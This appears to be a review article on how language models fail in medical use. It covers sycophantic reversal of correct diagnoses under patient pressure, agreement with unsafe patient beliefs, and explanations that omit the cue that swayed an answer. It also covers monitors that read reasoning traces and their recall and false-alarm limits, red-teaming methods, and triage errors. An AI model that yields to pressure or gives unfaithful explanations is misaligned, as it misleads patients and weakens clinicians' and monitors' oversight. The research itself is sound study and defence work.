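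Invented sources raised acceptance from 1.99% to as much as 3.08% in the first message, but lowered it from 8.69% to as little as 5.67% after the model had answered. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model can examine a source more closely when it doesn't have to answer the medical question in the same reply. Supplying the verified answer in the model's instructions helped only a little after a challenge, when acceptance was still 6.30%.

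### Patients who withhold or invent

A patient can also mislead a model without arguing with it. Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, had five models question a simulated patient, played by Claude Opus 4.5, and then give a diagnosis. They used 85 cases and 17 settings, for a total of 7,225 conversations. In one setting the patient cooperated fully. Ten settings changed one kind of behaviour, either mildly or severely, and six combined two severe behaviours. The table shows diagnostic accuracy (%) in four of them:

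| Model | Cooperates | Withholds | Invents | Withholds and invents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 74.1 | 63.5 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 63.5 | 49.4 | 32.9 |

Patients in the "invents" setting made up symptoms, exaggerated real ones or contradicted themselves. Each model's accuracy fell 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as it did when patients withheld information. But this ratio depends on the scripts. A withholding patient would reveal a fact if the model asked about it directly, explained why it mattered and offered reassurance. The scripts included no similar remedy for invented symptoms, and there is no common scale for comparing how severe the two behaviours are.

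To see whether two behaviours together do more harm than they should, Luo and colleagues assume that each one independently removes a share of the correct diagnoses:

expected accuracy = accuracy with A × accuracy with B ÷ accuracy with a cooperative patient

For Claude Opus 4.6, with A as withholding and B as inventing, this gives an expected accuracy of 0.682 × 0.553 ÷ 0.776 = 0.486. Its actual accuracy was 0.294, 60% of that. The combined drop was also larger than the sum of the separate drops. Withholding alone lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points and inventing alone by 22.3, a total of 31.7, but together they lowered it by 48.2. The effect varied by model, and Gemini did slightly better than expected with this pair.

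For example, a 59-year-old man had brief vertigo that began when he rolled over in bed, which suggests a harmless inner-ear problem. All five models diagnosed it when he only withheld information or only invented details. When he did both, exaggerating how long the attack had lasted and withholding the facts that would have corrected that impression, four models diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain. Qwen got it right by asking whether the vertigo had started when he changed position.

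Incoherent speech was harmless by itself, but adding it to invented symptoms lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 40.9%. The average result was worse than expected in all three combinations that included invented symptoms, and close to expected in the other three.

Some of these wrong diagnoses were reasonable given what the patient said. In another case, a man with a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug invented a headache and a painful neck, and most of the models diagnosed meningitis. Claude asked about his medicines and learned about the drug. The models had no examination findings or laboratory results to check the story against. No doctors interviewed the same simulated patients, so it is unclear how many would have done better.

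### A test that adapts to the model

The tests so far use messages or behaviours that researchers fixed in advance. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used an automated adversary that read each answer and chose its next move based on it. They sampled 100 MedQA questions that each model had first answered correctly and gave the adversary up to five rounds. It overturned 94% of the answers on average, usually within three rounds, and 69% for o4-mini, the most resistant model.

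These figures describe the effect of a persistent adversary, which is much worse than that of an ordinary patient. A test that stops at the first success can reach a high total even when the odds in each round are moderate. If each round had an independent 43% chance of success, five rounds would overturn 94% of answers (1 − 0.57⁵). The adversary could also alter the question, so the result combines the effects of social pressure with those of edits that cause errors even in a single prompt.

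### Updating on evidence or giving way

A model should change its diagnosis when new evidence calls for it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, revealed 1,035 cases piece by piece and let models revise their answers. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 76.5% on its first answers to 94.8% on its final ones. In the commercial models, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by a factor of up to 10.6. A test that counted every change as a weakness would have penalized these models for using the evidence.

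Measuring the effect of a patient's insistence requires keeping the evidence the same while the patient argues. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,391 cases and nine models. The patient described the case once and then, over three turns, repeated a belief about the diagnosis without adding any symptoms. Two control patients named no diagnosis. One asked neutral questions, to show how much answers change without pressure, and the other only expressed doubt.

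In control conversations with neutral questions, MedGemma-27B abandoned a diagnosis it had rated as fully confident 1.9% of the time. In conversations with unexplained doubt, it did so 26.7% of the time, and the difference is the effect of the disagreement. Across all nine models, doubt alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, often to something the patient had never mentioned.

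When the patient named a wrong but similar disease, models adopted it 32.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest models in the study, did so in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. These two almost never accepted a disease that the researchers had made up, whereas Gemma-3-27B did so half the time. Every model became less accurate on the MedQA cases, even though some of the abandoned diagnoses were wrong to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points when the patient suggested the similar disease.

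Comparing responses to correct and incorrect suggestions also helps distinguish updating from giving in to pressure. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues waited until a model had rejected a wrong option, then suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Models often switched to the right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. A model weighing the suggestions would have accepted the right answer much more often.

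In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that after four increasingly sceptical messages about PubMedQA questions, GPT-5 had abandoned 88.4% of its right answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. They suggest that models defend wrong answers with more confidence. Another possible explanation is the answer format, which allows "maybe". Models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, perhaps because a noncommittal answer is easy to defend, and many of the wrong answers may have been of this kind.

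Giving way is most dangerous when the patient wants permission to do something unsafe. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 five-turn conversations in which a patient pushes for this, for example by playing down symptoms that need urgent care. Across 20 models, the share of replies that supported the unsafe belief was:

| Turn | What the patient does | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the question | 5.9% |
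| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

Most of the models could therefore give the safe advice but abandoned it under pressure. At turn 3, 46.3% of replies were too vague to count as either safe or unsafe, so the drop there is not a recovery. The arguments always came in the same order, so it is unclear whether articles are more persuasive than friends or just came later. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which simulated emergency patients demanding care against guidelines, five persuasion tactics worked about equally well, with success rates of 35% to 39%.

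### Simulated and real patients

Most of these patients are language models or fixed scripts. Luo and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 to play the patient because it carried out all nine scripted behaviours in a pilot, while GPT-5.1 carried out only two. A patient that follows its script reliably makes an experiment easier to interpret, but it is not necessarily lifelike.

By default, simulated patients are too helpful. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and a lack of variety as their most common faults, and *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found their speech more polite and orderly than that of real patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared newer models with people trained to act as patients and found that the clinical content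 was close but the style and emotion still differed.

Outside medicine, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service systems succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. Accuracy measured with a "cooperative" simulated patient therefore probably overestimates accuracy with real patients, who forget things and answer a different question from the one asked.

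The scripted difficult patients may be harder to deal with than real ones. They keep insisting however good the explanation is, when a real patient might be persuaded. Few real patients invent symptoms throughout a consultation. These tests are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but they can't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

### Whether reasoning models hold out better

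On Kim and colleagues' diagnostic cases, OpenAI's reasoning models kept their first diagnosis through all four challenges 83% to 85% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4.1 and 39% for GPT-4o. The difference was small on PubMedQA, where the reasoning models kept their first answer 12% to 17% of the time and the other two did so 8% to 9% of the time. The models also differ in ways other than reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

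Joy and Farhan compared matched runs with more and less reasoning, counting the turns of pressure before a model first agreed to something unsafe. More reasoning added 1.80 turns for gpt-oss-20b, 0.43 for Qwen3-4B and 0.27 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It reduced the count by 0.41 turns for Phi-4-mini, though that model's reasoning version is trained separately. In Ping and colleagues' study, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave in most often after a challenge (14.1%) and gpt-oss-120b least often (0.4%), and both are reasoning models. Manoranjan and colleagues turned reasoning off, so their results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna don't show how reasoning affects newer models under pressure.

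Ping and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the sentences in 235,765 traces from two reasoning models. After a challenge, the models gave in less than 2% of the time when they wrote little about their own earlier answer, but about 77% of the time when sentences about it made up more than 40% of the trace. Second-guessing may lead a model to give in, but a model that is already going to retract its answer would also write about that answer. Ping and colleagues accept that the traces can't settle this. Researchers could test whether the second-guessing comes before the change of answer or only accompanies it by cutting the traces off early and having the model continue from there, as Linzmayer and Elhadad did with misleading cues.

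## Catching a wrong answer by reading the reasoning

A wrong answer does less harm if someone catches it before anyone acts on it. The clinician using the system could notice the error, or a monitor could read every answer and flag the suspect ones. Neither needs to know how the model reached its answer, as long as the text looks different when the answer is wrong.

### A monitor that looks for outside influence

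After measuring how often false cues misled three models, Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether a monitor could pick out the misled answers. Their monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, chosen because oversight research usually has a weaker model check a stronger one. It read the medical question without the cue, together with either the trace or the response. It did not see the correct answer. It then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the answer.

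An answer counted as corrupted if the question contained a false cue and the model chose the option the cue supported. The researchers compared corrupted answers with the same model's answers to the same questions without a cue, whether right or wrong. They left out answers where the question contained a cue but the model did not choose the option it supported.

They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the uncorrupted answers would trigger a false alarm, then calculated:

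recall = corrupted answers flagged ÷ all corrupted answers

The monitor worked with two different prompts. A neutral prompt gave general instructions, while a guided one also listed warning signs, such as deferring to a guideline that isn't in the case or drawing a conclusion that goes further than the reasoning. The last column shows recall with a stricter threshold that allows only 1% false alarms:

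| What the monitor read | Neutral prompt | Guided prompt | Guided prompt, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b trace | 46% | 78% | 65% |
| R1-14B trace | 18% | 41% | 29% |
| R1-14B response | 18% | 32% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b response | 9% | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 response | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The monitor's best result was 78% when reading a trace and 32% when reading a response. Those figures come from different models, but the gap is wider for gpt-oss-120b alone, at 78% against 23%. Having more text to read doesn't explain the gap, because R1-14B's traces were about seven times as long as gpt-oss-120b's and the monitor did much worse on them.

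The guided figures are probably too high, because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the list of warning signs after studying the same data. The neutral prompt avoids that problem, and with it the best trace still outperformed the best response, 46% to 18%.

Corruption was harder to catch when the text never mentioned the cue. The researchers calculated the probability that a corrupted answer would score higher than an uncorrupted one, where 0.5 is chance. With guidance, this was 0.95 for gpt-oss-120b traces that mentioned the cue and 0.77 for those that didn't, though there were only 29 traces without it. For GPT-5.4's responses it was 0.79 and 0.67, and nearly two thirds of that model's corrupted responses left the cue out.

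The test was also easier than the real task because the monitor had a clean copy of the case, so it could detect when a trace relied on a guideline that the case didn't contain. In a hospital, the monitor would probably have the same record as the model, including the false statement, so a claim taken from that statement would look well supported. For this reason, Linzmayer and Elhadad accept that their detection rates for fabricated evidence are close to an upper bound.

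When there was no cue, the monitor's scores barely separated wrong answers from right ones (0.51 to 0.61 on the same scale). The researchers intended this, since they had asked the monitor to look for outside influence, but it means that a low score is little evidence that an answer is correct.

### Most alarms are false when corruption is rare

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 answers through a monitor, and 20 of them are corrupted. With 78% recall, the monitor catches about 16. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 980 answers, which is 49. Staff would have to review 65 answers, and about one in four would be corrupted.

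share of alarms that are real = corrupted answers flagged ÷ (corrupted answers flagged + false alarms)

At 32% recall, the monitor catches about six corrupted answers and raises the same 49 false alarms, so about one alarm in nine is real. At the 19% recall for GPT-5.4's responses, it catches about four.

A stricter threshold helps if the monitor can read a good trace. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor reading the gpt-oss-120b trace still makes 13 catches, with ten false alarms. A monitor reading GPT-5.4's responses makes about one catch, also with ten false alarms. These figures are rough, because only about a dozen uncorrupted answers determine where the 1% threshold falls.

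### Why detection and faithfulness need separate evidence

A monitor can catch a wrong answer even when the model's explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a hint leads a model to diagnose leukocyte adhesion deficiency in the silver-haired boy, and the model writes a justification that mentions neither the hint nor his hair. A monitor may still flag the answer because the argument is so poor. A monitor can also miss an error when the explanation is faithful. A model might misremember a guideline, base a dose on it, and cite it as the reason in its trace. A monitor that doesn't know the guideline would let the dose through.

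Li and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test whether a reasoning trace is faithful separately from whether monitoring it works. To show that a trace is faithful, researchers have to connect it to the model's internal computation. For monitoring, they have to show that a particular monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases.

Two experiments outside medicine illustrate this. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 looked for security flaws in computer code, and three OpenAI models voted on whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The three models were given the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Their verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one case, all three models accepted a claim about a memory overflow that could not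 happen.

The task was hard but possible. A human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original labels (kappa 0.56), while the jury's agreement was much lower (kappa about 0.15).

Li and colleagues also found some evidence connecting the model's stated reasoning to its answers. When they suppressed a pattern in its internal activations associated with identifying a flaw, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. That difference is borderline statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that a well-informed monitor can fail than that the stated reasoning was faithful.

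In the second experiment, some questions included a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 correctly sorted all 22 test cases into those where the claim had changed the model's answer and those where it hadn't. But GPT-5.4 also had the correct answers, and checking only whether each final answer was right would have given the same result, so its perfect score doesn't show whether the reasoning trace was useful.

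Linzmayer and Elhadad's monitor did better on a similar check. Its performance hardly changed when they compared the corrupted answers only with other wrong answers, so it must have detected something besides the error.

Li and colleagues want anyone making a claim about oversight to list which links in the argument they have tested and which they are assuming. In their example, a university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases, but it could not present the trace to students as an account of how the model reached its answer. The same distinction would apply to a hospital that monitors traces and also shows them to doctors.

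### Whether doctors reject wrong advice

People tend to accept advice from machines too readily, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

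About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with the original advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the whole loss came from those cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

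The trial report attributes the loss to automation bias, but the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Two reviews describe studies that fill this gap. In one study of 223 participants, covered by *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI advice lowered health professionals' accuracy below their baseline.

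*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came without written reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped.

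### Whether an explanation helps them

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, or with a chain of thought.

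Radiologists who saw GPT-4's chain of thought were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors.

Their own breakdown doesn't support that conclusion very well. It shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, depending on what GPT-4 had got right:

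| GPT-4's output | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis much less often when they saw the chain of thought than when they saw the list, but no less often than when they saw the diagnosis alone. They also agreed with a right diagnosis at least as often when the chain of thought behind it was wrong as when it was right. If they had been checking the reasoning carefully, at least some of them should have hesitated when it was faulty.

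Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote a chain of thought and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, though this left fewer cases. The chain-of-thought advice was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the study provides little evidence about how doctors respond to convincing errors.

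Earlier studies support the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Citations let a doctor check an answer against sources that the model didn't write. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology a system that searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

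Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system's advice corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. What mattered was whether the physician thought that a source supported the advice:

| Situation | No source seemed to support the advice | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

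The physicians were good at rejecting wrong advice when its sources looked irrelevant, but poor at it when a source seemed to fit. However, they judged the sources after reading the answer. Those already persuaded by the answer may have been more willing to see support for it, so the citation didn't necessarily change their minds. The numbers for wrong advice are also small.

Telling doctors where to look may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians were given six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher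 (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The colours warned the physicians about particular cases, so they didn't have to spot the problem by reading ChatGPT's reasoning. The trial can't show how much the colours helped, because the same group also saw the benchmark figure. The approach may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, since three models could share a mistake and all rate it highly.

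### The US test for reviewable advice

In the United States, whether a doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation can decide whether the software is a regulated medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance that it last revised on 29 January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The software must meet four conditions:

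- It does not process medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients or caregivers fails the third condition, so the FDA counts it as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some products.

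For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers identify the input data, describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and alert the professional to missing or unexpected data. It adds that professionals will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one example, software for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a treatment guideline.

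FDA does not accept that software for time-critical decisions can meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't said which decisions are time-critical.

Software that hides its reasoning trace doesn't automatically fail the test, because FDA's recommendations don't call for showing the trace. A developer can instead show the doctor the guideline and the relevant results, and the doctor can decide whether they justify the recommendation.

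An explanation that didn't produce the answer is a harder case. The "basis" for a recommendation could mean the evidence that supports it or whatever led the software to make it. For a program that simply applies a guideline's criteria, these are the same. For a language model they can differ, as when a misleading referral letter influences the diagnosis but the explanation doesn't mention the letter. The developer could list the whole medical record as an input, but that wouldn't direct the doctor to the letter.

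The guidance doesn't say which meaning applies. In discussing the fourth condition, FDA mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might describe, and it doesn't ask for evidence that an explanation is faithful. A developer could therefore argue that a plausible explanation with good sources is enough. That argument is defensible if the purpose is to let doctors check the recommendation against the evidence, but weaker if the purpose is to stop them from relying on the software, because the trials suggest that doctors often accept wrong advice even when they can review it.

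FDA's concern about urgent decisions rests on the idea that automation bias gets worse when people have little time. That is reasonable, but the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The agency also prefers software that offers several options to software that gives a single directive. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the list of five was the format with which radiologists most often repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice. (That system would have been a device in any case, because it interpreted scans.)

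EU law has no matching exemption for advice that a professional can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device that an outside body must assess. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, and that the people overseeing those systems be able to override them and stay alert to automation bias. Neither law sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

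### Testing the reasoning adversarially

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail before it fails in use. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 clinicians, students and engineers tried 376 prompts on ChatGPT and sorted the bad responses into problems of safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. *The PIEE Cycle* proposes a more formal process that begins by defining the goal and listing the system's known defences and weaknesses. In one of its examples, a children's emergency department checks how reliably a model triages babies with fever.

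Grading only a model's responses can miss cases where it reached the right answer for a bad reason. Sorin and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Reasoning red teaming in healthcare*, subtitled "not all paths to a desired outcome are desirable". Linzmayer and Elhadad cite the article as a call to review chains of thought as part of clinical oversight.

A tester could add an unconfirmed penicillin allergy to the record of a patient who should avoid penicillin for another reason. The model's advice to avoid it would be correct, but a trace that relied on the added allergy would reveal a weakness that could harm other patients. Reading the trace would not catch a model that used the allergy without mentioning it, so testers should also remove the allergy and see whether the advice changes.

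Researchers could use the same method to test whether traces help doctors. They could plant errors in records, show some doctors only the response and others both the response and the trace, and count how many wrong and how many right answers each group rejected. None of the trials described here did this, and none showed doctors the trace of a reasoning model.

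## Failures that matter when patients use the system directly

A doctor can check a model's advice against the patient in the room, but a patient at home has to supply the facts, judge the reply and decide what to do, usually without medical training. If the parent of the silver-haired boy describes only his infections, because his hair has always been that colour, the model's input lacks an important clue. Its reply about common childhood infections would sound sensible, and the parent could not tell that the reasoning was based on incomplete facts. The parent may then act on the reply, or wait, without anyone else seeing the mistake.

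### What people ask, and where

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. A language model sorted them into 12 kinds of request, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human experts. General information was the largest category. Nearly one in five conversations was about personal symptoms or conditions, according to Infinitus' *Most health questions aren't general*. Infinitus, which has a commercial interest in healthcare AI, argues that the true share is higher because many "general" questions concern a particular treatment or disease, but some of those questions probably came from students and professionals.

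Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026) reports that people on phones were far more likely than people on computers to ask about their own or a relative's symptoms. Phone users also asked more personal questions in the evening and at night, when doctors are harder to reach.

*Chatbot health use reveals personal and practical needs* points out that the data show what people asked but not what they did next. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier studies, found that evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice comes mostly from what they say they would do. In those studies, people expected to follow a chatbot less closely than a physician. Because there is so little evidence of what people actually do, researchers cannot use the rate of wrong answers to calculate how many patients are harmed.

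Some of this use has moved to dedicated products. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users in January 2026. That version was not available in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, but US users could connect their medical records, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*.

### People with a chatbot did no better than people without one

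Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized study with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read a description of an illness, imagined having it, named the conditions it might be and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

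When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

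In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left necessary information out of their first message, and only seven of them added more later. A larger share of the models' knowledge was lost after they had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions from the model's list.

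These participants were not ill, and they had a written description to copy from. Real patients know their own symptoms but may describe them less clearly. The models date from 2024 and none was a reasoning model, so the study doesn't show whether a reasoning model would ask better questions or explain its advice more clearly. Better exam scores would be weak evidence of either improvement, because the models' scores on related MedQA questions hardly predicted how well people did with them. Simulated patients were also a poor guide, since they did better than real people with the same models. According to Syfrah, a larger trial that compared DeepSeek with a search engine and aimed to recruit 6,360 people has finished.

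### False reassurance

The most dangerous failure is a reply that persuades someone with an emergency to stay home. A delay of hours can be fatal, and the patient has no reason to seek a second opinion.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results, and varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances to make 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

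Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency prompts (51.6%) and over-triaged 83 of 128 prompts about problems that patients could monitor at home (64.8%). In most of the over-triaged cases, it recommended seeing a doctor within weeks, and it never recommended going to an emergency department in these cases.

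The 51.6% comes from only two scenarios: an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a further test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none of 128. If the researchers had pooled all six emergencies, the miss rate would have been 17% (33 of 192). The result shows that the product could miss emergencies that develop gradually, but not what share of real emergencies it would miss.

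The explanations seem to show how the errors happened. In the asthma case, the response described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the product was running a thinking version of GPT-5-mini, and the model was prompted to give its explanation before its triage choice. The explanation could have influenced the choice, but the researchers did not test this by editing it, and they saw only the response, not the thinking that preceded it.

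One comparison suggests that a reason ChatGPT Health stated may have affected its advice. Without test results, it sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department all 16 times. With results, it failed to do so five times, and some of its explanations called the normal potassium and creatinine levels reassuring. The asthma case did not show this pattern, with 15 misses out of 16 without results and 13 with them, so this is tentative evidence from a single scenario.

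Test results also affected a safeguard, a banner offering crisis support. When a 27-year-old man described suicidal thoughts and a possible method, the banner appeared in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 with normal blood test results. The triage recommendation was the same in both groups. A separate program may control the banner, so the failure may not have come from the model's reasoning.

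### How much the format matters

People don't usually ask a chatbot for a single letter, and ChatGPT Health's prompt also told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. These are the results for the four versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

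| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter only | 20.8% |

In every miss in the 50.0% row, the judges scored the advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges, two language models, had to fit each such reply into one of the four levels. A physician who read two of the free-text replies to the emergency cases judged both safe.

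Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the original rate depends heavily on the method of measurement. They are right that a single letter loses information, but asking for one doesn't always exaggerate the danger, and in their rewritten cases it made the models look safer. In a different asthma case, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely.

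A conditional plan also leaves the last decision to the patient. It works if the patient has a meter, reads it correctly and then goes to hospital. None of the formats let the model continue the conversation, so they don't measure how many patients would meet all three conditions.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested newer models on ordinary free-text replies. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots, twice each. Specialists graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them:

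| Measure | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage on 50 high-risk questions | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Major safety errors on all 150 questions | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Clinically consistent replies on repeating a question | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The high-risk questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is only four questions, so its true rate could be quite different. The researchers deliberately made a third of the questions high-risk, which is probably a far larger share than chatbots get in practice. They graded only the final replies.

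### Needless alarm

Sending too many people to a doctor is usually less harmful than missing an emergency, but it takes patients' time and money and can cause anxiety. Patients may also learn to ignore the advice.

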